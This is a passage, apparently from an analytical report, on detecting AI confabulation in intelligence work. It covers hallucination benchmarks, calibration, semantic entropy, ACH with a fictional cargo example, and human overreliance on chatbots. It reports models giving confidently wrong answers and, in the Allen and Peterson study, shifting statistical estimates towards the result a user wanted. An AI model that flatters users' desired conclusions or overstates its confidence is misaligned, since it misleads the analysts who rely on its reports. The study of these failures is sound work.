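The testing company Artificial Analysis asks many models hard factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of questions answered wrongly among all those the model did not get right. On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent and Command A+ at 14 per cent.

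That rate can mislead because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. With both figures, a reader can calculate the percentage right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial answer or none | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
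| GPT-5.5 (April 2026, older questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but it usually guessed when it lacked the answer. Gemini 4 Carbon declined far more often and gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. For an intelligence report, declining is usually better than guessing. However, a low rate does not measure knowledge. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the older questions, at 1 per cent (Artificial Analysis).

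Models improved quickly over the year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. The best score rose to 33 in April 2026 and 54 in November 2026, even though the company had by then removed the questions that most models could answer.

Newer models are not always more cautious, so an agency that upgrades its model may get more confabulations along with more correct facts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was more accurate overall than its predecessor but made slightly more false factual claims. It also reports a "surprising number" of cases in which the model answered confidently while unsure. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

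### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest signal is a number from 0 to 100 that the model gives with its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the measure penalises bluffing heavily, since a model that says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

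Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed among four options and always gave their confidence as 25 per cent would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models.

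*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) used a task closer to an analyst's work than multiple-choice questions. It gave six models a folder of invented financial documents and 41 questions, most of which required linking several documents. When the folder also contained irrelevant files, accuracy fell for all six models, by between 4 and 18 percentage points, but their confidence did not fall to the same extent. GPT-5.6-sol gave 118 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, with an average of 98, but only 81 per cent of them were right. Claude Fable 5 did better, with 89 per cent right at an average confidence of 93.5.

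Across the six models, 72 per cent of the wrong answers in the full folder had a stated confidence of 80 or more. The marking program had rejected some correct answers because of their wording, and Sánchez's provisional revised scoring lowered the figure to about 50 per cent. Even under the revised scoring, an analyst who checked only answers with a stated confidence below 80 would have missed about half of the errors.

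A model's stated confidence can be worthless on an unfamiliar task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. Confidence varied mainly by model, since some routinely give higher numbers than others.

Reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred answers, probably makes a model's probabilities a less reliable guide to its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities matched its accuracy closely before this stage and less closely afterwards. *Position* (2026) cites later studies that found the same effect.

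*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as a user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's and up to 60 per cent when it was presented as the model's. An analyst could therefore paste the claim into a new session and present it as a colleague's, which may at least remove this bias.

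### Asking the same question ten times

A model that is guessing often guesses differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. Counting different wordings would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Their software instead collects several answers, usually ten, and a language model compares them. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The software then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

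SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

x is the question, c is a group of answers with the same meaning, and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer falls into that group. The sum is over all groups. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the software instead uses the share of answers in each group, which worked about as well.

Suppose an analyst asks ten times which company supplied the vacuum pumps. Seven answers name a company in Hamburg, two name one in Rotterdam and one names one in Trieste. The semantic entropy is:

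−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the ten answers named ten different companies, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If all ten named the Hamburg company, the entropy would be −(1 × ln 1) = 0, whether or not that company had anything to do with the pumps.

Researchers usually judge such a score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect separation gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Across 30 combinations of small models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

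For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the draft into claims, wrote questions that each claim might answer, and collected three new answers to each question. They tested this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Little is written about these people online, so this was a fair test of rare facts. The method separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly. A draft with 200 claims would need at least 600 extra answers, which software can easily produce.

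The main tests used questions without any documents, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they were given the relevant passages. The 0.79 therefore applies to recall from memory and may not hold for a summary of the clerk's report.

The grouping can also go wrong. One model said in one answer that a British television service had launched on 1 October 1998, and in another gave only the year. The software treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm. An analyst would get the same false alarm if some answers gave "3 March" and others "early March".

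Inconsistent answers can still reveal confabulation in newer models. In the *Nature* experiment, the software asked the model each question twice, had it compare the two answers, and withheld the answer if they disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Asked once: right | Asked once: wrong | Asked twice: right | Asked twice: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
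| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Asking one extra question removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models. It also removed some right answers, so every model would have dropped on a leaderboard that counts only accuracy. An intelligence service should usually accept that tradeoff, since an analyst can look up a missing fact but may not notice a false one.

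### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small program that reads some of the numbers a model computes while it answers. Developers run the model on questions with known answers, record those numbers, and train the probe to predict from them whether the model's answer is right. The trained probe needs only one answer instead of ten. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a probe trained to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. On Llama-2-7B, it beat probes trained on right and wrong answers but did not match methods that require ten times as much computation to run.

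An agency can use a probe on an open model that runs on its own computers, but the seller of a commercial model may not give access to the internal activations that a probe reads.

Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe did worse on kinds of question it had not been trained on, and its average AUROC was only 0.69. A service could train a probe on thousands of trivia questions, but it wants to use the probe on questions about a new shipping network, in a language that few of the trivia questions covered. It probably has no known answers for such questions to test the probe on.

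### Can the score become a probability word?

ICD 203 gives analysts likelihood terms with percentage ranges. Software can validly translate a model's 98 per cent confidence into "almost certain", which covers 95 to 99 per cent, only if the model is calibrated, so that about 98 per cent of the answers it gives at that level are right. GPT-5.6-sol averaged 98 per cent confidence on its most confident answers in the full folder, but 81 per cent of them were right, so the accurate term for those answers was "very likely".

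An agency could correct for this by recording how often the model is right at each level of confidence and using that record to choose the probability term. Even then, 118 answers are a small sample. If they were independent, the true rate could be from about 74 to 88 per cent, which covers parts of both "likely" and "very likely". The real uncertainty is larger because the answers came from only 41 questions, each asked three times. The record would also apply only to that model version and that kind of document.

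Semantic entropy is further from being a probability that the answer is right. A score of 0.80 nats does not correspond to "likely", and seven matching answers out of ten do not mean the Hamburg company has a 70 per cent chance of being the supplier. Only a test on similar questions could show how often answers with that score are right.

Even a perfectly calibrated number may answer a different question from the analyst's. Suppose a model is 97 per cent confident that the clerk's report describes fourteen crates of pumps reaching the plant. This is confidence in an extracted fact, meaning what a document says. The analyst has to judge whether the plant is using the pumps to enrich uranium. If the clerk has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and there is a 10 per cent chance that pumps delivered to this plant are for enrichment, the result is:

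0.97 × 0.8 × 0.1 = about 8 per cent

In ICD 203's terms that is "very unlikely", while an analyst who carried over the model's 97 per cent would have written "almost certain". The directive also separates an event's likelihood from the analyst's confidence in the judgment (for example, "high confidence") and tells analysts not to put both in one sentence. That confidence depends on factors such as the quality of the sources and the gaps between them, which the model's 97 per cent does not measure.

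*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds that a model's stated confidence may be a learned way of speaking, and that users may trust a precise number too much even when the model is well calibrated on average. It seems better to use these scores inside the agency to decide which claims an analyst should check first, and to let the analyst choose the probability words.

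### Errors that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that vary at random. If the model names the same Hamburg supplier every time, that answer falls outside their definition, even though it has no more evidence behind it than one that varies. They acknowledge that their method does not help with consistent errors.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how serious this gap is. They collected 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if every answer had the same wrong meaning. The table gives the range of AUROC scores for four small open models on trivia and science questions.

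| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| The model's own verdict on whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, on the kind of question it trained on | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, on a different kind | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe on a different kind, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

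Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the second group because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for being identical. It often scored below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little, which made the repeated errors look more reliable than those answers. The drop in the probes' scores is more informative because the selection didn't force it. The models' internal numbers apparently give less indication of an error when the model makes it every time.

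A probe on a second model, which reads the first model's answer, recovered part of the loss. Of the questions on which one model repeated an error, a larger model from another company repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent. But models share many errors, as the earlier tests of agreement between models showed, so a second model cannot catch every error.

The problem may grow as models improve. In Tan and colleagues' tests, larger models gave far fewer wrong answers that varied when the question was repeated, but about as many, or slightly more, that stayed the same. Ding's comparison of two GPT-4.1 models suggests the same pattern. In the *Nature* experiment, the wrong answers left after the second question, between 9 and 20 per cent of the total, were those where the model's answers agreed. Repeated questioning still removes many errors from current models, but a consistent answer does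 little to guarantee that it is correct.

A model's uncertainty does not reveal that a source document is false. If a hostile service plants a false invoice from a Hamburg company in the files, a good model will name that company ten times out of ten, with high stated confidence and perhaps nothing unusual in its internal activity, because it has read the invoice correctly. An analyst can find the fault only by asking where the invoice came from or looking for evidence that contradicts it.

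An earlier model's invention, such as the date of 9 March that the translation model added to the clerk's interview, can have the same effect on a drafting model. If the agency had translated the recording ten times, the date might have changed from one version to the next. A service that wants to use disagreement as a warning should therefore repeat the translation as well as the final draft, starting from the original recording each time.

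## Do structured analytic techniques catch invented evidence?

A model's output will not show uncertainty about a false invoice or an invented date that is already in the files, so an analyst has to look for the fault in the evidence and the reasoning. Structured analytic techniques are meant to help with this. American intelligence officers developed many of them as optional aids. After the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate, American and British agencies made them a standard part of training, although hardly anyone had tested whether they worked.

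### Three procedures, step by step

In a quality of information check, the analyst lists all the evidence behind a judgment and marks the items the judgment depends on. For each of those, the analyst reads the original report, looks for independent corroboration, and checks whether anyone has withdrawn or corrected the report. The analyst also rereads reports that colleagues dismissed earlier, notes ambiguous wording, and records how much confidence each source deserves. A confabulated item should fail when the analyst looks for the original report, because there isn't one.

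A key assumptions check tests the reasoning behind a judgment. The analyst writes down the judgment and everything that has to be true for it to hold, including what seems too obvious to mention. For each assumption, the analyst asks why it should be true, when it might not be, and what would happen to the judgment if it were wrong. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for language models that sorts assumptions into well supported, reasonable and fragile, and builds alternative explanations from the fragile ones. When a model has written the draft, the list should include "every fact here came from a document", an assumption few analysts would have thought to write down when people did all the drafting.

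The third procedure is analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which Richards Heuer of the CIA devised to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. It has eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, which should exclude one another and together cover every possibility.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a table with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, and rate how well each item fits each explanation.
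4. Remove items that fit all the explanations equally well.
5. Add up only the ratings that count against each explanation, and provisionally favour the one with the least against it.
6. Test how far the result depends on a few critical items.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the rejected ones.
8. Name future events that would strengthen or weaken the conclusion.

Step 5 leaves out the supporting ratings because much of the evidence in a typical case fits several explanations, so even a wrong explanation can have plenty of support.

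### A cargo with one invented fact

Suppose the *Halcyon Reach* really is carrying pumps for a coffee factory. An analyst has three possible explanations and five items of evidence, one of which a model invented. The analyst rates how well each item fits each explanation, from +2 (very well) to −2 (very badly).

| Item | Pumps for enriching uranium | Pumps for freeze-drying coffee | Smuggled cigarettes |
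|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The manifest lists 14 crates of pump assemblies. | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2. The buyer has made freeze-dried coffee for nine years. | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| 3. The ship's tracking signal stopped for six hours. | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4. The shipper invited customs officers to open the crates. | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| 5. The pumps have seals made for uranium gas (invented). | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Total against, items 1 to 4** | −2 | −1 | −3 |
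| **Total against, all five items** | −2 | −3 | −5 |

Coffee has the least genuine evidence against it. The invented item puts uranium ahead, and an analyst who rejects any explanation with a −2 would drop the true explanation. The +2 in the uranium column did not affect the result, because ACH does not count supporting ratings. ACH therefore gives some protection against invented support but none against an invented contradiction.

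Step 6 can expose the problem. The analyst removes each item in turn and adds up the ratings again:

| Item removed | Uranium | Coffee | Cigarettes | Least against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −3 | −5 | Uranium |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −4 | Uranium |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | −5 | Uranium and coffee tie |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | −3 | Uranium |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | −3 | Coffee |

Only removing item 5 puts coffee ahead, so the analyst knows which passage to find before anyone boards the ship. This does not prove that item 5 is false, since removing a true and important fact would have the same effect.

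Removing one item at a time can fail if the model has invented two. Suppose it also wrote that the buyer had ordered centrifuge parts, which adds another −2 to the coffee column and brings the total to −5. If the analyst removes either invention alone, coffee still has −3, and uranium stays ahead with −2. Coffee moves ahead only if the analyst removes both. The analyst should therefore also remove items in groups, taking out everything that came through the same model, document or informant. That requires a provenance record, because the table doesn't show which rows have a common origin.

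The analyst can also treat the possible invention as an explanation by splitting the coffee column in two, one for coffee with five genuine items and one for coffee with a false item 5. The first still has −3 against it, while the second has only −1, which puts it ahead of uranium. "Item 5 is false or machine-made" cannot simply become a fourth column, because it could be true along with any of the other three.

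The new column comes out ahead too easily, because ACH counts only contradictions and an explanation can always avoid them by including the claim that the conflicting evidence is false. American analysts reasoned similarly when they dismissed Iraq's account of its aluminium tubes as a cover story. The new column is therefore a good reason to look for the passage behind item 5, but it is weak evidence that the cargo is harmless.

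If the analyst cannot see the passage, the likelihood of an invention matters a great deal. Leave the cigarettes aside, and suppose that before item 5 appeared there was a 10 per cent chance that the pumps were for uranium. If they are, there is a 30 per cent chance that the draft would mention such seals. If they are for coffee, there is a 2 per cent chance that the model would invent them. The chance of uranium is then:

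(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.03 / 0.048, or about 63 per cent

If a leading question raised the chance of invented evidence to 10 per cent, the resulting probability would fall to 25 per cent. The rating would be −2 in both cases, although the higher probability might justify an inspection and 25 per cent would hardly justify a boarding.

Software can do some of the recalculation. Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026), in *Analytica*, describe a system in which a model splits a forecast into smaller claims, model-driven programs score each claim from 0 to 1, and a weighted sum gives the overall score. A user can edit or remove any claim, and the system updates only the parts that depend on it. If the claim about the seals scored 0.9 and had a weight of 0.4, cutting its score to zero would lower the conclusion's score by 0.36. The best version answered 71 per cent of 736 economic,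 financial and political forecasting questions correctly, but the main tests did not measure whether users would find a planted false claim. The model also chooses the weights, so an analyst should question those as well as the scores.

### Do the techniques help people?

The most informative experiment on ACH involved 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had about 14 months' experience on average. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, gave a random half of them ACH training before the test. Each analyst then had to decide which of four imaginary tribes a captured man belonged to. They were given 12 facts about him, such as his age and language, along with how common each characteristic was in each tribe and each tribe's share of the population. Combining this information by Bayes' rule gives the Conda tribe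 a 46 per cent chance, ahead of the Dengo at 31 per cent.

| Result | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took account of the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Relied only on evidence against each tribe, as ACH requires | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

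ACH did not make the analysts more accurate, though few of them applied it as designed. Most of the trained group added up evidence both for and against each tribe. This was sensible because it used more of the information, but it makes the experiment better evidence about ACH as people practise it than about Heuer's exact method. The analysts' neglect of the tribes' sizes is more worrying, because ACH has no step for asking how common each explanation is to begin with. An analyst who uses it on a suspicious ship gets no reminder that very few ships carry weapons parts.

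The last row of the table is the most encouraging result for catching invented evidence. Testing how much a conclusion depends on its assumptions is close to the step that exposed item 5, and the trained analysts did it far more often. But this experiment contained no false items for them to find. The instructions stated that the man had taken a truth serum and that everything he said was accurate.

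The same 50 analysts also filled in a questionnaire. Their probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the untrained group. The ACH group's probabilities were also slightly further from the correct ones, although both differences could have been due to chance. ACH did help analysts recognise the most useful facts. The correlation between their ratings and a mathematical measure of usefulness was 0.68, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group, but this did not lead to better answers.

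Simple arithmetic did more for accuracy. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100, the average error fell by 35 per cent. Averaging the adjusted probabilities of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent, and most of the benefit from averaging came from the first few analysts. An agency could easily average the probabilities of a handful of analysts, but this would not help if they had all read the same invented item.

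A British doctoral researcher tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff, using a scenario adapted from the American intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to give too much weight to evidence because of when it arrived. However, the groups were small, so the experiment had only about a 45 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

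In that experiment, the possibility of deception influenced participants' views of an item's credibility more than any other factor, so people do think about lying sources when a case suggests it. It is unclear whether they would be as suspicious of a model, which has no motive to lie. Participants also rated each item's credibility, but this version of ACH left those ratings out of the totals, so an item that a participant marked as doubtful could still count in full against the true explanation.

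Other trials are no more favourable. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment with 24 people. ACH reduced bias among those with no experience of analysis but not among those with some. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), 191 law students investigated a suspect. Whether or not they had learned ACH, the students looked mainly for evidence that might clear the suspect, so there was little bias for ACH to correct. Only about a third of the ACH group used the table.

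A more recent experiment came closer to testing doubtful evidence. Its 62 participants, Dutch analysts and officer cadets, compared pairs of explanations using evidence labelled as high, medium or low in credibility. About 83 per cent changed their answer when a change in the labels should have led them to. Nearly everyone whose choices suggested that they weighed evidence for and against changed their answer, compared with three of the nine whose choices fitted ACH's rule of counting only evidence against an explanation. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to apply that rule mechanically to a model's claims.

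Even in this experiment, the researchers told participants how credible each item was. None of these researchers hid a fabricated item among genuine ones and counted how many people found it. An agency could run this test cheaply by adding an invented fact to half of its training exercises. Until somebody does, the case for using ACH against confabulations rests on the logic of step 6 and on the finding that training makes analysts more likely to carry out that step.

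### A record that others can challenge

Defenders reply that the techniques have purposes besides accuracy. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommended ACH particularly for controversial questions on which analysts want to leave "an audit trail". A reviewer who disagrees with the conclusion about the *Halcyon Reach* can ask where the −2 beside item 5 came from, whereas individual judgments are much harder to pick out and question in a paragraph of fluent prose about the same cargo.

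The audit trail is useful only if the analyst's conclusion follows from the table. Dhami and colleagues found that 9 of the 25 trained analysts reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently from one item to the next. Someone who challenged a rating in such a table might be disputing a number that had little influence on the analyst's conclusion.

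The same results also give the defenders some support. The researchers could compare conclusions with earlier workings for only 16 of the 25 untrained analysts, all of whom were consistent. Every analyst in the ACH group left enough on paper for somebody to notice a mismatch. A visible inconsistency is better for a reviewer than unrecorded reasoning, provided that someone reviews the table.

Organisations also use "ACH" to mean different procedures. Analysts following a British Ministry of Defence handbook score how likely each item of evidence would be if an explanation were true, then add up the scores, so supporting evidence also counts. Readers of a finished ACH table therefore need to know which rule produced the totals.

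### What happens when a model runs the techniques

Zhong and colleagues built a test called HypoArena from 988 real documents, including research papers, company filings and accident reports. They removed the conclusions, kept the facts, and asked 15 models to propose explanations worth investigating. Each model did this once directly and once when it could choose from a library of 12 analytic skills, including ACH, an assumptions check and devil's advocacy. A separate model compared the answers in pairs to produce ratings similar to chess ratings. Its ranking of the models agreed closely with the human experts' ranking.

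The skills raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six. The largest gain was 88 points, for Kimi K2.5, and the largest loss was nearly 60, for Claude Opus 4.6. Eight of the 15 models moved by less than 10 points, which is small given that the best and worst models were more than 300 points apart. Stronger models did not consistently gain more or less than weaker ones. An agency therefore can't assume that telling its model to use ACH will improve the analysis, and should compare the results with and without it. Newer models may respond differently.

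The effect of the skills varied with the kind of work, which the average doesn't show. In the published ratings for accident investigations, the closest of the six subjects to intelligence analysis, 12 of the 15 models did better with the skills. Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 75 and 129 points on the scientific subjects, where it had to put forward a single explanation, but only 9 on accidents. The skills may be more useful when the task is to keep several explanations open.

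Zhong and colleagues also noticed that some models worked out several plausible explanations but left most of them out of the final answer. They call this candidate compression. It could be dangerous with a doubtful cargo report, because "the item is false" might appear in the model's working but never reach the analyst. The analyst should therefore see every explanation the model considered, with a reason for each one it dropped.

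HypoArena measures the quality of explanations, and its facts come from genuine documents, so it cannot show whether a model would notice a false one. It also does not test whether hints about the desired result sway a model, as Allen and Peterson found with their hospital data. One hint was "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", and another stated the opposite aim. A sound overall analysis would have found that mergers raised prices by about 2 per cent. When the user wanted to show no increase, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much lower estimates than they did under the neutral request. The same happened when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops.

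They measured the shift towards "no increase" as a share of the neutral estimate:

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

A model that found a 2 per cent rise when asked neutrally and 0.5 per cent under pressure would score 0.75. These models wrote and ran statistical code, so their answers could look methodical and still lean towards the result the user wanted. The experiment did not use ACH, but filling in an ACH table involves many small judgments that similar pressure could skew. An analyst could test for this by asking for the table three times, once neutrally, once to show that the cargo is nuclear and once to show that it is harmless. A person should then rate any cell that changes between versions.

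### Which steps should stay with a person?

A model can fill in a table of 12 items and four explanations in seconds, with a reason for each of the 48 ratings. Suppose it justifies the −2 against coffee by writing that food factories never use corrosion-resistant seals. That is a new factual claim, and the model may have invented it too. The claim has no row in the table and no citation, and a support check on the finished report would miss it because it doesn't appear there. A table that looks more complete may contain more of these claims. Each reason that affects the result needs a source, just as the items do.

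*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that limits what a model can do to an argument. The tool divides an argument into parts that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished. For the cargo, the claim is that the pumps are for uranium, and the grounds are that they have special seals. The warrant, often unstated, is the rule connecting the two, that only uranium plants need such seals. A rebuttal might be that chip factories also pump corrosive gases. Separating the warrant from the grounds helps because an analyst who finds that the seals are real can still challenge the rule.

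The tool keeps two layers. The first holds the parts of arguments taken from the documents, and nobody can change it during the analysis. The second is the working argument, which records whether each part came from a document or someone added it later. A model can propose changes to the working argument, but they take effect only when a person accepts them. If the software misreads a document, the error stays in the first layer, and a person has to notice it and mark it as questioned or rejected in the second.

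The evidence for GroundWork is still thin. Four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, tried it. The intelligence example is a demonstration scenario. Vink and colleagues did not measure how many false claims people accepted. Someone who has to approve 48 proposals may click through them without much thought, which is a form of automation bias. The design is still better than letting a model edit the argument directly, because the record will at least show who accepted the claim about the seals.

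Models seem best suited to suggesting explanations. In HypoArena, explanations from the three strongest models ranked above those the researchers drew from the experts' own documents. A wrong suggestion does little harm because the analyst can reject it, but the analyst can't choose an explanation that is missing from the list. Models can also draw up the table and propose evidence to look for. Ordinary software should do the additions and removals because it will give the same totals every time.

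A person should confirm that each important item has a source passage before it enters the table, and decide which items share an origin. A model that invented item 5 is a poor check on its credibility. The analyst should also rate the few cells that decide the result, preferably before seeing the model's ratings, and write the final judgment. In the cargo table, that means rating item 5 and perhaps item 3 by hand. If there is time for only one of these tasks, the analyst should look for the source passage for item 5, because without it there is nothing to rate.

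## Which checks fail when time is short?

Finding the passage behind one doubtful claim takes a few minutes, which is manageable when an analyst only needs to know what one ship is carrying. Suppose instead that five analysts receive 2,000 machine-written claims in an eight-hour shift, and that 2 per cent of them, or 40, are confabulations. If comparing a claim with its source takes four minutes, the team has time to check 600 claims, or 30 per cent. If the analysts choose claims at random and a careful check always gives the right answer, they will find about 12 of the 40 confabulations.

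A detector that looks for signs of uncertainty in the model could help. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of the inventions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound claims. It sends 32 inventions and 196 sound claims to the analysts, who need about 15 hours to check all 228 and find the 32 inventions. If they spend the other 25 hours on unflagged claims chosen at random, they will probably find one or two more inventions.

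Now suppose a commander wants the whole file in an hour. The five analysts have 300 minutes between them, enough for 75 careful checks.

| Method | Inventions found in a full shift | Inventions found in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 12 of 40 | 1 or 2 |
| Detector, flagged claims read in any order | 32 | 10 or 11 |
| Stricter detector (catches 50%, wrongly flags 2.5%) | 20 | 20 |

The stricter detector setting performs worse than the other over a full shift but better when analysts have only an hour, because it flags only 69 claims and they can read them all. But it misses 20 invented claims, so the team should return to the other setting's longer list after the deadline.

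The analysts could instead spend 79 seconds on each of the 228 claims. Even if this caught only half of the flagged inventions, they would find 16, more than they would find by checking 75 claims carefully. But they would also mark the other 16 as checked, and later readers would have less reason to recheck them.

### Why the missed errors may be the most convincing

The detector in the first example misses eight invented claims, which end up among 1,772 unflagged claims. About one unflagged claim in 220 is false, compared with one in 50 before screening. Readers are right to trust these claims more, so they are less likely to notice the eight that are wrong.

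Those eight are probably not a random sample, because detectors based on uncertainty tend to miss fabricated claims that a model repeats every time. Such claims often fit the rest of the file, so an analyst skimming for anything odd may miss them too.

People also lose cues they rely on with human advisers. Human experts express uncertainty, qualify their advice and sometimes admit that they don't know, according to a 2026 article from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. These signs prompt the listener to question the advice. An invented sentence from a model about a Hamburg supplier may contain none of them.

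### Do people trust AI more in a hurry?

Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments, with 1,372 people in all, to test how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender." The experiments used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

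The first experiment had 359 participants, about two-thirds of whom could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to answer some questions correctly and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. People without the chatbot got 46 per cent of the questions right. Those who had it got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was not. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 per cent of the time. Access to it also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 on a scale of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong.

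The second experiment tested time pressure directly. The researchers gave 228 people 30 seconds per question and another 257 as long as they liked.

| Result | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after consulting the chatbot | 80% | 67% |
| Followed wrong advice after consulting the chatbot | 75% | 72% |
| Frequent users' accuracy when the chatbot was right | 80% | 71% |
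| Frequent users' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 20% | 12% |
| Accuracy on a question without the chatbot | 47% | 33% |

The deadline made people less accurate, but there is no sign that it made them more willing to follow wrong advice. Without a deadline, they already followed wrong advice about three-quarters of the time. Some of the lost accuracy may come from people running out of time, because the researchers counted missing answers as wrong.

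An earlier experiment, reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), did find that time pressure increased reliance on AI. The researchers asked 316 people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some participants saw a countdown for the whole session and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per patient. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of poor recommendations that participants' answers matched.

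| When the AI's advice appeared | Overreliance, no clock | Overreliance, clock | Time per patient, clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the question | 41% | 59% | 41 seconds |
| After the person's own first answer | 36% | 44% | 55 seconds |

Average accuracy hardly changed, because people who copied the AI also copied its good answers. When the advice came with the question, the accuracy score was 77 per cent without time pressure and 74 per cent with it. An agency that tracked only its analysts' overall accuracy could therefore miss a large rise in uncritical copying.

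The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies differed in design and participants. Shaw and Nave's participants chose whether to open the chatbot, and those who did already followed most of its errors, so time pressure could not increase that rate by much. Swaroop and colleagues showed the advice automatically, and their participants were more sceptical from the start. The timing of the pressure may also matter. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao in which people who had less time to reconsider their first answer usually relied on the AI less.

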